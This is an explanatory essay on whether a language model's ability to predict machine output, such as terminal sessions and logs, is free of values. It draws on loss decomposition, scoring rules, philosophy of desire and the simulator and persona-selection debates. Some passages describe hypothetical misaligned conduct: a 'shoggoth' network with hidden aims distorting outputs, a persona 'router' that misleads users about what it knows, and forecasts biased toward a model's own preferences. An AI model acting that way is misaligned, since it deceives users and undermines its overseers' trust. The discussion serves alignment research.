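# Whether the environment-simulating part of a language model is value-neutral

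## Text written by people and text produced by processes

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Its developers train it on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it becomes good at predicting what comes next. People wrote much of that text, including novels, news reports, forum posts and letters of complaint. Machines produced some of it, such as server logs, error messages, weather readings and database tables, without anyone choosing the words. A model that learns from both can write like a person and also predict what a computer will print or what a thermometer will read.

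Whether a model's ability to predict text produced by processes carries human leanings is an open question. People who speak of a model's "world knowledge" often assume that this part resembles a calculator and that values enter only where the model imitates people. Two lines of thought about AI safety depend on the answer. One is the imitation-based alignment argument that a model trained on human text will have human-like dispositions and is therefore safer. If much of a model's ability comes from text that no person wrote, this argument may apply to less of the model than it seems to. The other is the view that the network is a neutral engine that runs human-like characters. If the engine has leanings of its own, decent characters are not enough to determine how the whole system will behave.

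### From next-token prediction to an assistant

A model reads text as tokens, each a short word or a fragment of one. At every position, it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The training penalty, called the log loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, and 6.9 for a probability of 0.001. After each batch of text, gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. This first and longest phase of training is called pretraining, and a model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

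*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why predicting the next token is harder than it may seem. A model needs the procedure for long multiplication to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, and something like a psychology of the characters to continue a story. In the paper's example, the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a story in which Linda asks David for a reference and David, who secretly wants the same job, writes her a lukewarm one. To do this, the model has to represent, to some degree, what David wants and what Linda has not found out. The paper calls such a simulated character a persona, whether it is a real person, an invented one or an AI system.

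Given a question, a base model may produce four more questions instead of an answer, as if continuing an exam paper. Marks and colleagues recount that in 2021 Askell and colleagues addressed this by placing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, which made a helpful reply the likely continuation. Developers now also use post-training, running the model on dialogues with users and adjusting its weights until the replies match the developers' preferences. The character speaking in those replies is the Assistant. On this account, post-training selects the Assistant from the many personas learned in pretraining and refines it, while much of the rest of the predictive machinery stays in place.

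Some of that machinery has little to do with conversation. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6, a post-trained model, for a poem about cats, but left out the formatting that normally marks a user's turn. Instead of writing a poem, the model closed a quotation mark and some brackets, then produced the technical footer of a Jupyter notebook, a file format in which programmers mix code and prose. The footer even included the version number of the Python installation. Notebook software writes such footers, although a person might well have typed the request.

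The footer is an example of environment text, in which a program, an instrument or a physical process determines each next token. The request is author text, in which a person, or a model writing as a person, chooses each next token. Ordinary training data contains both. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorts a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 formats, including personal blogs, news articles, comment sections and "Structured Data" (tables, datasheets, spreadsheet files). These labels are based on a page's style and purpose, so they match the distinction between author text and environment text only roughly. For instance, dictionaries count as structured data even though lexicographers write them.

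Software produces purer environment text. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, itemise the data for a stage that NVIDIA inserts between pretraining and post-training. About 6 billion of the 500 billion tokens, or 1.2 per cent, come from system logs and the logs of software builds and automated tests. Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, went further and trained models to simulate whole computer systems. The training data include execution traces, which are step-by-step records of a running program, and public recordings of terminal sessions.

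### One session, line by line

A terminal is a window in which a person types commands and the computer prints text back. In a recording of it, author text and environment text alternate every few tokens. Suppose a researcher has received a file that ought to hold 500 measurements:

```
$ wc -l march.csv
412 march.csv
$ rm march.csv
$ ls
notes.txt
$ # should be 500 rows, asking Dana to export it again
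```

The person types actions (*a*), and the machine prints observations (*o*). The history (*h*) is everything that comes before a given action. The session is the sequence a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, a₃, o₃, a₄. The dollar signs are part of the observations, since the machine prints them to show that it is ready.

The first action, `wc -l march.csv`, counts the lines in a file. The person chose each token, within limits. The option `-l` is likely after `wc` because people count lines more often than bytes, and `march.csv` has to name a file the person believes exists. Predicting this command requires knowing what people in this position want and how they usually get it. For example, someone who starts a session by counting rows is probably checking a delivery of data.

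The program `wc` and the contents of the disk determined the reply, `412 march.csv`. Some of its tokens are much harder to predict than others. The file name repeats the command, so a predictor needs only the rule that `wc` prints the count first and the name after it. The layout depends on the system, since a Mac puts spaces in front of the number and most Linux machines do not. No rule helps much with `412`, because it depends on how many line breaks the file holds, and nothing earlier on the screen shows that. A predictor that gave equal probability to every number from 1 to 1,000 would have a loss of 6.9 nats on this token. Giving more probability to round numbers, which are common in data files, would increase the loss here because 412 is not round.

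The person then types `rm march.csv`, which deletes the file, though the machine would have accepted any command. To predict this, a model has to connect the number 412 with disappointment. This person expected more rows, considers a short file worthless, and tends to delete things, whereas a more careful colleague would have renamed the file and kept it. The command therefore reflects a trait of the person, and a model that predicts it well has learned something about such traits.

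The second observation is empty apart from a new dollar sign. `rm` normally prints nothing when it succeeds, so the lack of output indicates that the file existed and is now gone. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) uses file deletion to illustrate how each action in such an environment changes the machine's internal state and produces an observation, which may reveal only part of the change. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026), a study of terminal agents at Microsoft Research, calls terminal output a lossy projection of the machine's state. The screen shows errors and file contents, but not most of the file system. A predictor of the output therefore has to keep track of parts of the state that the output doesn't show.

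That matters two lines later, when the person types `ls`, perhaps out of caution, and the machine lists what remains in the folder. The name `march.csv` has appeared three times, so a predictor that relied on copying would print it again, but a good one leaves it out. The listing shows `notes.txt`, which the predictor can't deduce from the history but might guess, because people often give files that name. The program `ls` determined this token by printing a name that a person had chosen earlier.

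The machine ignores everything after a `#`, so the last line has no effect on it. The researcher wrote that line for whoever reads the session later. Predicting it requires some knowledge of colleagues, botched exports and mild irritation.

### How the loss divides

The probability that a model gives to a whole text is a product: the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and one may group the terms of a sum in any way one likes. Grouping them by what fixed each token gives, for the session above,

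log p(session) = log p(a₁ | h₁) + log p(o₁ | h₁, a₁) + log p(a₂ | h₂) + log p(o₂ | h₂, a₂) + …

where h₂ consists of h₁ followed by a₁ and o₁, and each later history grows in the same way. The log loss is the negative of this, so for a session of any length

loss = − Σ log p(a | h) − Σ log p(o | h, a).

The split into two sums is exact. The first sum, the policy term, is the penalty for failing to predict what the person does, and the second, the environment term, is the penalty for failing to predict how the machine responds.

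The terms "policy" and "world model" come from research on agents, which are systems that act in repeated steps. Qwen Team define a policy as a mapping from states to actions, and a world model as a mapping from states and actions to the states that follow. Looser definitions are safer for a language model. Its policy is whatever in it selects actions, and its world model is whatever in it predicts what happens next, given a situation and an action. During pretraining, the actions in the text are other people's. Each is a demonstration, a recorded choice that the model learns to reproduce, and the persona is the character whose choices the model is predicting.

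Pretraining normally keeps both terms. As Singhal and colleagues note, it typically leaves no tokens out of the loss, so `412` and `rm` count equally. Later training on agents' work often drops the environment term and computes the loss only on tokens the agent wrote.

Grouping tokens by their source does not guarantee that the environment term contains only facts about the environment. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with a toy problem in *Shaking the foundations*. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one, and a model learns from records that omit this knowledge. In those records every opened box contains a prize, so the model learns that p(prize | box opened) = 1. That is correct for boxes the expert opens, but when the model itself picks a box at random, the true probability is one half.

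Terminal recordings have the same structure. People mostly type the names of files they know exist, so a model trained on their sessions learns that `wc` followed by a name returns a count. If the model then makes up a file name, it is liable to predict a count for a file that doesn't exist. The term that was supposed to describe the machine therefore also reflects what people knew when they typed the commands.

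### Why the network does not divide with it

Two terms in a loss would mean two separate parts in a model only if each term had weights of its own. Suppose one set of weights produced the predictions of actions and another set those of observations. The policy term would then adjust only the first set and the environment term only the second. A standard language model has a single set, θ, and the same layers process every position on the page, whoever or whatever filled it. The gradient, which is the list of nudges to the weights, is the sum

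∇L(θ) = ∇L_policy(θ) + ∇L_env(θ),

and both parts land on the same numbers. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, who train agents on the two terms together, state this explicitly. One separation does survive in their set-up. The model reads from left to right, so within a single pass the output of a command cannot affect the prediction of the command that came before it. It can still affect the weights that will produce the next such command.

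How much training on outputs affects the prediction of commands depends on the angle between the two gradients. After a small step of size η that lowers the environment loss, the policy loss changes by approximately −η (∇L_policy · ∇L_env). If the dot product is positive, learning to predict outputs also improves the prediction of commands, and if it is negative, that prediction gets worse. If the gradients are perpendicular, the policy loss does not change, to a first approximation. Shared weights therefore make interference possible but not certain. *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) reports nearly perpendicular gradients for an agent's reasoning and its tool calls, so joint training follows a compromise direction that is best for neither. However, an agent writes both its reasoning and its tool calls, so the angle between commands and machine output may be quite different.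 Even if the average loss on one set of commands did not change, behaviour could still change elsewhere.

Some tokens also exert a stronger pull than others. Lu and colleagues calculate that, under the log loss, the pull on the correct token's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. In the session above, a copied `march.csv` at p = 0.99 exerts a pull of 0.01, while `412` at p = 0.001 exerts a pull of 0.999, even though the model has the least to learn from it. Over many sessions with different counts, these pulls largely cancel out, but a model trained repeatedly on one recording may memorise it. Lu and colleagues therefore replace the log loss on observations with one whose pull is p(1 − p), which fades for tokens the model gives very low probability, such as identifiers and random strings. Singhal and colleagues leave hashes and timestamps out of the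 loss.

Shrivastava and colleagues come closest to isolating whether lessons about the environment reach the policy. Their agents learn by reinforcement. An agent attempts a task in a terminal, automatic tests check whether it succeeded, and training makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely. When they added the environment term, the larger of their base models solved 10.79 per cent of a public set of terminal tasks, against 5.17 per cent with reward alone. They then took an agent already trained with both, removed the reward and the whole action term, and continued training for up to 100 steps on terminal output only. Nothing in that loss marks one command as better than another, but success rates still changed, at best by +3.8, +10.0 and +5.2 percentage points on three sets of tasks and by −3.9 on a fourth. When they gave the environment term too much weight in joint training,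 some runs collapsed into sessions whose output was easy to predict and useless for the task.

Singhal and colleagues found a larger effect in the opposite direction. They trained one model on agents' work with the tool responses included in the loss and another with those responses left out, then gave both identical further training. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, the first model solved 27.5 per cent and the second 37.8 per cent. They guess that long, noisy outputs took capacity away from learning the agent's own actions. The two studies differ enough in data and training stage that their results need not conflict, and in both, including machine output in the loss changed how well the model acted.

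True information about the environment may not have caused the change. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) rewarded agents in a text game of household chores for predicting the outcome of each action. For comparison, they rewarded other agents for matching outcomes taken from unrelated moments of the game.

| Training | Correct predictions (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
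|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 11.5 |
| True outcomes | 57.0 | 37.3 |
| Mismatched outcomes | 27.3 | 34.6 |
| Rewards by coin toss | 52.8 | 30.4 |

Agents that had learned falsehoods about the game acted almost as well as those that had learned the truth. Their training also shaped the reasoning they wrote before each prediction, so it is a less direct test than training on raw terminal output. The reward-free runs of Shrivastava and colleagues would need the same control to show how much of the gain came from what the terminal really printed. The result casts doubt on the hope that environment text is harmless because its content is factual, since here the behaviour changed whether the content was right or wrong.

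### Three senses of neutral

"Value-neutral" means different things when it describes a record, a prediction or a body of training data. A record is *choice-free* if its contents do not depend on what people chose to do or write down. A prediction is *preference-free* if it does not shift with how desirable the outcome is. Training data is *disposition-free* if it does not change how the model behaves when it writes as a person or as the Assistant. A disposition is a stable tendency to prefer, choose or act in certain ways.

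A baker might forecast tomorrow's bread sales by averaging the last thirty days in the shop's ledger. The forecast is preference-free, because the average is the same whether the baker hopes for a busy day or a quiet one. The ledger is not choice-free, because it records what customers chose to buy on days when the baker chose to open. If an apprentice spends the winter copying out the ledger and has grown stingy with the free rolls by spring as a result, then the ledger, though every figure in it is correct, was not disposition-free for that apprentice either.

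The three senses require different evidence. Tracing where a record came from shows whether it is choice-free. The `412` is not, because somebody decided what to export, even though `wc` counts the same way for everybody. Testing whether predictions are preference-free requires an experiment that holds the evidence fixed, changes only which outcome would be welcome, and checks whether the probabilities move. A model that raised the probability of 500 rows because the researcher wanted 500 would fail this test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears to when it favours the coin-toss result that leads to the task it prefers. Testing the third sense requires training a model with the data and without it, then comparing how the two versions behave in conversation.

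The terminal experiments meet that last requirement only in part. They compare models trained with and without a loss on machine output, but they measure only the share of tasks solved. An agent can get better at navigating a file system without any change in its honesty, caution or treatment of users. The experiments show that training on environment text can affect the part of a model that acts, but they leave open whether it can also change dispositions such as these.

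## The case that predicting an environment carries no values

The argument for neutrality starts from the log loss, the only measure of success in pretraining, which depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model lowers this loss by matching how often things happen, regardless of what anyone wants to happen. Such matching resembles belief, and many philosophers hold that belief alone cannot move anyone to act. On this view, a model could accurately predict agents with any goals, or a machine with none, without having goals itself.

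### Why the best forecast ignores wishes

Suppose that the file in the researcher's terminal session either holds all 500 rows or does not. Among sessions that look the same up to that point, a fraction p of the files are complete. The model gives a complete file the probability q. Its loss is −ln q if the file is complete and −ln(1 − q) if it is not, so the expected loss is

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

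The slope of this function is

L′(q) = (q − p) / (q(1 − q)).

The denominator is positive for every q between 0 and 1, so the slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it. The loss therefore has a single minimum, at q = p, whatever the researcher hopes. If 70 per cent of such files are complete, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.61 nats, compared with 0.76 for a wishful forecast of 0.9 and 0.69 for a noncommittal 0.5.

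Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score strictly proper if reporting the true distribution gives a better expected score than any other report. They treat scores as rewards to maximise, but most recent work treats them as penalties to minimise, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), and so does language-model training. The definition applies to a whole vocabulary of tokens as well as to two outcomes. With the log loss, the extra expected penalty for a wrong forecast equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero only when the two are identical.

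Some natural-looking penalties do not make the true probability the best forecast. If the penalty were 1 minus the probability given to what happened, its expected value would be linear in the forecast q, so for an event with true probability p = 0.7, the best forecast would be 1. Training on that penalty would teach a model to exaggerate the probability of likely outcomes, whether or not they were desirable.

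A wish could change the best forecast only if the penalty included a term that represents the wish. Suppose training also subtracted b × q from the penalty, to reward confidence that the file is complete. The penalty would then be lowest where (q − p) / (q(1 − q)) = b, and with p = 0.7 and b = 0.5 the best forecast would rise to 0.78. Pretraining has no such term. Post-training often rewards outputs that people like, so the proof covers only base models.

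The proof applies to `rm march.csv` just as it does to `412`. The best probability for the deletion is the fraction of people who would delete the file at that point, even if deleting it is rash. Strict propriety therefore gives no reason to treat environment text differently from author text. The difference appears when someone uses the predictions. A `412` sampled from the model is a guess about a machine, whereas a sampled `rm` deletes a file if the model is connected to a real terminal. The argument needs an account of how believing differs from wanting to explain why the guess in particular should be free of values.

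### Beliefs fit the world and desires change it

Philosophers usually trace the account to David Hume, who held that a true belief copies how things are, whereas a desire doesn't copy anything. *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) describes the modern version, in which the two states differ in their "direction of fit". The paper retells the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's story about a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the purchases don't match the shopping list, the man has made a mistake in what he bought, but if they don't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record.

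Like the detective, a model that predicts terminal output is the one corrected when it doesn't match the world. If it gave a high probability to `500` and the machine printed `412`, training changes the model's weights, not the file. On Michael Smith's definition, which Sobel and Copp examine, a belief tends to disappear when its holder perceives that it is false, while a desire tends to persist and to dispose its holder to bring about what is desired. The model's expectation of 500 rows is a belief by this test, because a good model that has seen `412` stops expecting 500 from the next count of the same file. The researcher still wants 500 rows after seeing `412`, and so asks Dana to export the data again.

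The most widely held theory of desire, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes it, supports the same conclusion. On this theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. A network in pretraining takes no actions, so it has no obvious way to desire anything about the file.

Sobel and Copp doubt that anyone has managed to define direction of fit. If perceiving that something is false includes believing that it is false, Smith's definition of belief is circular. If perceiving means only that the thing looks false, the definition fails in ordinary cases. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road still believes the road is dry. Some desires also change in response to evidence. A fair-weather fan, for example, stops wanting a team to win when it starts losing. The Stanford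 Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports little sign of a consensus and mentions "besires", proposed states of mind that would have both directions of fit.

These objections show that the boundary is hard to draw, but a forecast of a row count is not a borderline case. Rival theories of desire are a greater threat to the argument. On one theory, which may go back to Socrates, to want something is to think it good. A model of human text has to keep track of what people think good, but this need not give it their desires, because predicting that people will praise honesty requires only a belief about people. On Timothy Schroeder's theory, a creature desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning, even if the creature cannot move. If so, we cannot conclude that a network wants nothing just because it does not act. But the theory still does not imply that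 the network desires 500 rows, since pretraining favours accurate forecasts whether files tend to be complete or short. At most, it would imply a desire to predict accurately.

### One predictor, any number of goals

*Simulators* (janus, 2022), a widely discussed essay by a pseudonymous author, argues that the facts don't require us to attribute any desire to the model, even a desire to predict. Its central claim, the *prediction orthogonality thesis*, is that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill, up to the limit of the model's own power. The essay derives this from an older thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, and the assumption that such agents are predictable. Getting better at prediction does not make the model worse at predicting unskilled agents or things without goals, such as the weather.

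The essay calls the network a simulator and the things it simulates simulacra. It compares the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern both rocks and people without sharing the people's aims. A network that writes a story about two enemies writes both characters, and it may have the ambitious villain fail because villains in stories usually do. Many prediction steps involve no agent. The essay's example is the year in a timestamp, which a model learns to predict by improving its picture of the world, without reference to anyone's goals.

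We would expect a network that wanted to predict accurately to write dull text, which is easier to predict, and to resist being switched off. The essay finds no incentive for either in pretraining. The training text exists in advance, and the network's guesses never become part of what it reads next, so training cannot favour a guess for its consequences. In *Janus' Simulators*, Scott Alexander illustrates the point with the example of a lost manuscript. A person trying to predict its words might call a librarian at Oxford and ask what it contained, whereas GPT just predicts text mechanically, even if it could explain how to make the call. He does not expect this to change as prediction improves, and he thinks the danger lies in the agents that a model might simulate.

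The lack of an incentive for a network to form aims other than prediction does not guarantee that it won't form them. *Simulators* leaves open whether a trained network is aligned to prediction or might form some other aim, and allows that the orthogonality thesis could fail if it did.

The comparison with physics also has limits. *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* argues that the network's output corresponds to a distribution over processes that might have written the text, and that a system can predict very well yet be bad at running simulations. In environment text, for example, if a page describes an experiment nobody has run, followed by the heading "Results", the best continuation under the log loss is whatever the page's writer would have put there, which may well be invented figures. A base model predicts documents, so how nature would have behaved affects its forecast only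 to the extent that it would have affected the page.

### Predicting a text and being its author

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, gave another reason to separate the predictor from the people it predicts. He argued that predicting a text is a different task from writing it, and harder. One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes themselves, as in 8633, 89, 97. The person who made the list only had to multiply 89 by 97, but a model reads 8633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest, which is far harder than multiplication when the primes are large. The same holds for a page that gives the output of a hash function, a scrambling procedure designed to be hard to reverse, followed by the original text.

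Arithmetic determines the tokens in these cases, but in others they depend on what happened in the world. Scientists copy their results from an instrument, but a model that has read only the methods section has to work out how the experiment went. Similarly, a reporter only has to find out what happened, while a model has to predict it. Yudkowsky extends the point to human mistakes, which people make without having to predict them. A predictor has to anticipate which mistakes they will make, but it need not be prone to them itself, just as an actress can play a blundering character without being a blunderer. He concludes that it would be surprising if networks trained on such a task came to think the way humans do.

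A critic in the discussion that followed agreed that the task does not stop at human-level intelligence but rejected much of the reasoning. Human brains also learn by reducing errors in predicting what their senses will deliver, and people predict plenty of processes that are not human. Physicists analysing data from the Large Hadron Collider, for example, had to model how enormous numbers of particle collisions would appear in a complex array of detectors. With unlimited resources, predicting everything one senses is as open-ended a task as predicting the internet. The critic therefore thought that any difference in how people and networks think must come from their data and from limits on their size and design. A network with limited capacity would not waste much of it on lists of random numbers. The most efficient way for it to predict someone's systematic errors may often be to reproduce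 the process that causes them.

Yudkowsky replied that he had been comparing the network's task with being a human, and that being human is not enough to solve that task. He was arguing against the belief that a system trained on human text can never surpass the people who wrote it, and the critic agreed that this belief was wrong.

If Yudkowsky is right, the ability to predict a factorisation or a laboratory result depends little on human psychology, so human values need not come with it. This does not establish neutrality, since an inhuman way of thinking could have inhuman leanings. The critic's physicists predict detectors very well and still want many things, which shows that skill at predicting an environment is compatible with having values. Any neutrality therefore has to come from how training shapes the predictor.

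### From operating system to shoggoth

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about how much agency the network itself has, apart from any persona it runs. They use "agency" to mean, roughly, having preferences about the future, reasoning about consequences and behaving in ways that bring about the preferred outcome.

The *operating system* view holds that the network runs the Assistant much as a neutral simulation engine would run a person, and that any goals belong to the Assistant rather than the network. In its strict form, the view holds that a post-trained model is still purely a predictor, though of a somewhat different simulated world. A looser form allows small additions that it does not count as agency, such as a filter that removes sexual content from everything the network writes. If the strict form is correct, a post-trained model's prediction of what the `wc` command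 will print should be as free of preference as a base model's.

On the *router* view, post-training may also create a mechanism for choosing which persona to run. A network trained to keep users engaged could switch personas until one holds a user's attention, even if no persona has the goal of engaging users. Marks and colleagues also imagine a network that can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to write as Bob whenever the Olympics come up and as Alice otherwise. Bob would be sincere, but the system as a whole would mislead its users. Marks and colleagues expect a router to be simple, with a goal that is easy to predict from its training. A router could still affect predictions of terminal output without distorting the rules by which `wc`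 works. For example, simulating a careless person's computer rather than a careful person's changes what its files are likely to contain.

On the *shoggoth* view, named after a tentacled monster in horror fiction, the network has aims of its own, perhaps alien ones, and wears the Assistant as a mask. Marks and colleagues compare it to an actor who has Hamlet call for higher pay for actors, except that the shoggoth need not have a human psychology. In an extreme and unfamiliar situation, it might stop playing the Assistant altogether. If this view is right, the network can distort machine output, such as a directory listing, for its own ends, just as it can distort the Assistant's lines.

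The disagreement is mostly about post-trained models. Marks and colleagues note that people typically regard base models as predictors without agency, and they leave aside the extreme view that even base models are shoggoths. They see the notebook footer that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in place of a poem as evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view. Other observations count against the view that the model is purely a predictor. For example, when given the first lines of a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax, with no dialogue around it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject. A pure predictor would sometimes have continued the list.

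Defenders of the operating system view can attribute this to "persona leakage", in which the Assistant's traits spread into everything the network writes. That explanation may be consistent with the engine having no aims of its own, but it doesn't make the predictions neutral. If the Assistant's preferences shift a forecast, as they appear to in the coin-toss experiment, the forecast is biased for anyone relying on it, whether the preferences belong to the engine or to the character.

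Agency without a persona is possible. Marks and colleagues point to networks that started from random weights and learned to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning, without human games to copy. They think this is less likely in language models, which can meet most of the demands of post-training by reusing personas they already have. That could change if developers train models at length on material unlike anything people handle. The paper's examples include industrial sensor readings and genomic data. Both are kinds of environment text, so the operating system view may be weakest for models that learn to act on such data.

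### From a neutral loss to a trained network

The proof identifies the best forecast for one situation, assuming that the forecaster can choose any q and minimises the expected loss. A real network is trained on a finite sample of text, has a fixed number of weights, and has to make forecasts for situations that are not in that sample.

Gneiting and Raftery show that fitting a model with a strictly proper score recovers the true distribution as the number of observations grows without limit, provided that the model can express that distribution. But most long stretches of text occur only once in a training corpus, so the network's forecasts for new ones depend on how it generalises from others. *Position* (2024), a paper on what statistical theory leaves unexplained about language models, stresses that more than one model can reach the lowest possible loss on test data. These models can behave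 differently on text unlike the data. For example, two predictors could agree on every text written before 2026, while on later texts one of them adds ten percentage points to the probability of whatever outcome the user hopes for. If the training and test data end in 2025, both have the same loss.

Even where there are data, training corrects a small bias only weakly. Shifting a forecast by a small amount δ from the true probability p raises the expected loss by about δ² / (2p(1 − p)) nats. Forecasting 0.6 instead of 0.5 for a fair coin adds 0.02 nats. If one token in a million is of this kind, the average loss rises by 0.00000002 nats, and training may leave the bias in place if removing it would make other predictions even slightly worse.

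Limited capacity can create a bias of this kind from scratch. Suppose a network is too small to distinguish coin tosses in computer logs from coin tosses in adventure stories. In the logs, the side that somebody hopes for comes up 50 per cent of the time, while in the stories it comes up 90 per cent of the time. If the two sources are equally common, the hoped-for side comes up 70 per cent of the time overall, so the best single forecast is 0.7, by the proof above. The network then expects tosses in logs to favour the side people hope for, even though the loss is neutral.

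A defender can answer that this is the kind of mistake that more training removes, and that larger networks can easily distinguish a log from a story. Some theory supports this. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 60 per cent of the events to which it gives a 60 per cent chance happen. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model is close to calibrated if no simple, gradual adjustment of its outputs would lower a proper loss by much. *L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) extends the guarantee to models fitted to finite data with an added penalty on large weights.

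A calibrated model can still show wishful thinking, however. For example, a model might overstate the chance of every welcome outcome by 0.1 and understate the chance of every unwelcome one by the same amount. When it forecasts 0.6, welcome outcomes happen 50 per cent of the time and unwelcome ones 70 per cent. If there are equally many of each, 60 per cent of these outcomes happen, and the model is perfectly calibrated at 0.6. The bias appears only when someone sorts the forecasts by how welcome the outcomes were, so no adjustment based on the number 0.6 alone could correct it.

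The defender can reply that a network able to represent what the characters in a text want already has the information to do this sorting, and would lower its loss by about 0.02 nats on each such token by using it. Pretraining therefore discourages wishful forecasts wherever they are common enough to affect the loss, and its objective has no term that would favour them. This reply is convincing for directory listings and row counts, which occur in huge numbers. It also fits the finding that the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not share the post-trained model's lean in the coin-toss experiment. For rare or new situations, the reply depends on the network generalising neutrally, which the loss does not enforce.

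## How much ability comes from data that no one wrote

The more of a model's ability comes from environment text, the more it matters whether that text is neutral. The proportion is hard to determine from a finished model, because the model learned from environment text and author text together. Researchers have therefore added a separate stage of training on data that no one wrote, and measured how it affects performance on language, mathematics and computer tasks. The data ranges from patterns made by random rules to the output of real terminals.

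### Grids that follow random rules

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once, each according to the current states of its neighbours. In the best-known example, Conway's Game of Life, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced such fixed rules with small neural networks, so they could produce as many different rules as they liked.

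Their grid is 12 by 12 cells and wraps around at the edges, so every cell has eight neighbours. Each cell is in one of ten states. The small network reads a cell and its neighbours and gives a probability for each possible next state, and the cell almost always takes the most likely one. Lee and colleagues set the network's weights at random instead of training it, run it from a random starting grid, and then draw new weights for the next sequence. Some of these random networks soon settle into repetition, so the researchers compress each run with gzip and keep it only if the compressed version is more than half the original size.

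Each grid becomes a series of tokens, one for each of its 36 patches of two by two cells. A cell has ten possible states, so a patch can be filled in 10,000 ways, and each way has its own token. A patch with the states 3, 0, 7 and 1, for example, becomes token 3 + 0 × 10 + 7 × 100 + 1 × 1,000 = 1,703. Two special tokens mark the start and end of each grid, so one time step takes up 38 tokens. The longest sequences used have 2,048 tokens, which is enough for 53 complete grids.

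A language model then learns to predict these sequences with the usual log loss. The first grid is unpredictable, so the loss there is about 9.2 nats per patch, the natural logarithm of 10,000. The later grids follow from the rule, but the model has not encountered this particular rule before and must infer it from the preceding grids. A patch's next state depends on the patch itself and a border one cell wide, so the model must also find the relevant information in nine particular tokens of the previous grid.

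After 164 million tokens of this, the model starts ordinary pretraining on human text. It keeps all its weights except those that connect it to its vocabulary, because a token such as 1,703 from the first stage has no meaning in English. Lee and colleagues compared the result with a model that had no first stage and with models trained first on nested brackets or web pages. The table gives their perplexity on text they had not seen. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss, so lower is better. A perplexity of 14 corresponds to choosing among 14 equally likely tokens.

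| First stage | Web text | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.66 | 8.11 | 1.92 |
| Automata | 13.82 | 7.70 | 1.84 |
| Nested brackets | 14.36 | 7.91 | 1.85 |
| General web pages | 14.69 | 8.14 | 1.89 |
| Educational web pages | 14.66 | 8.16 | 1.89 |

The automata reduced perplexity by between 4 and 6 per cent. On web text, this lowered the loss by only 0.06 nats per token, from 2.69 to 2.63, but the saving in data was considerable. When Lee and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion weights on 98 billion tokens of educational web pages, the version that had started with automata learned 1.6 times as fast. It matched the other version's final perplexity after about 61 billion tokens, so 160 million tokens of automata saved about 37 billion tokens of text.

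Lee and colleagues also tried giving human text an advantage. They extended the first stage on web pages to 1.6 billion tokens, ten times the amount of automata data, and let that model keep its vocabulary weights. The automata model still ended with a perplexity about 5 per cent lower. One possible explanation they offer is that a model new to human text first learns shallow local patterns, such as which words often occur together, whereas automata offer no such shortcuts. But both models then trained on billions of tokens of human text, so the extra web pages only slightly increased the amount one of them received. The result does not imply that automata could replace most of that text. With ten or more cell states, the benefit peaked at a moderate amount of automata data and then levelled off.

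The effect on reasoning tests was smaller and less consistent. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, the share that the model solved at the first attempt rose from 3.8 to 4.4 per cent, and the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent. On BigBench-Lite, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the automata model did no better with one attempt but much better with four, at 36.5 per cent against 25.9. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, it had no statistically significant advantage over a model without a first stage.

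### What carries over

Language models of this kind alternate between attention layers, which bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. To find out which type produced the benefit, Lee and colleagues reset one type at a time to random values before training on human text. Resetting the attention layers did the most damage for both web text and code. Resetting the MLP layers made little difference for code and helped with web text, perhaps because those layers had stored facts about automata that interfered.

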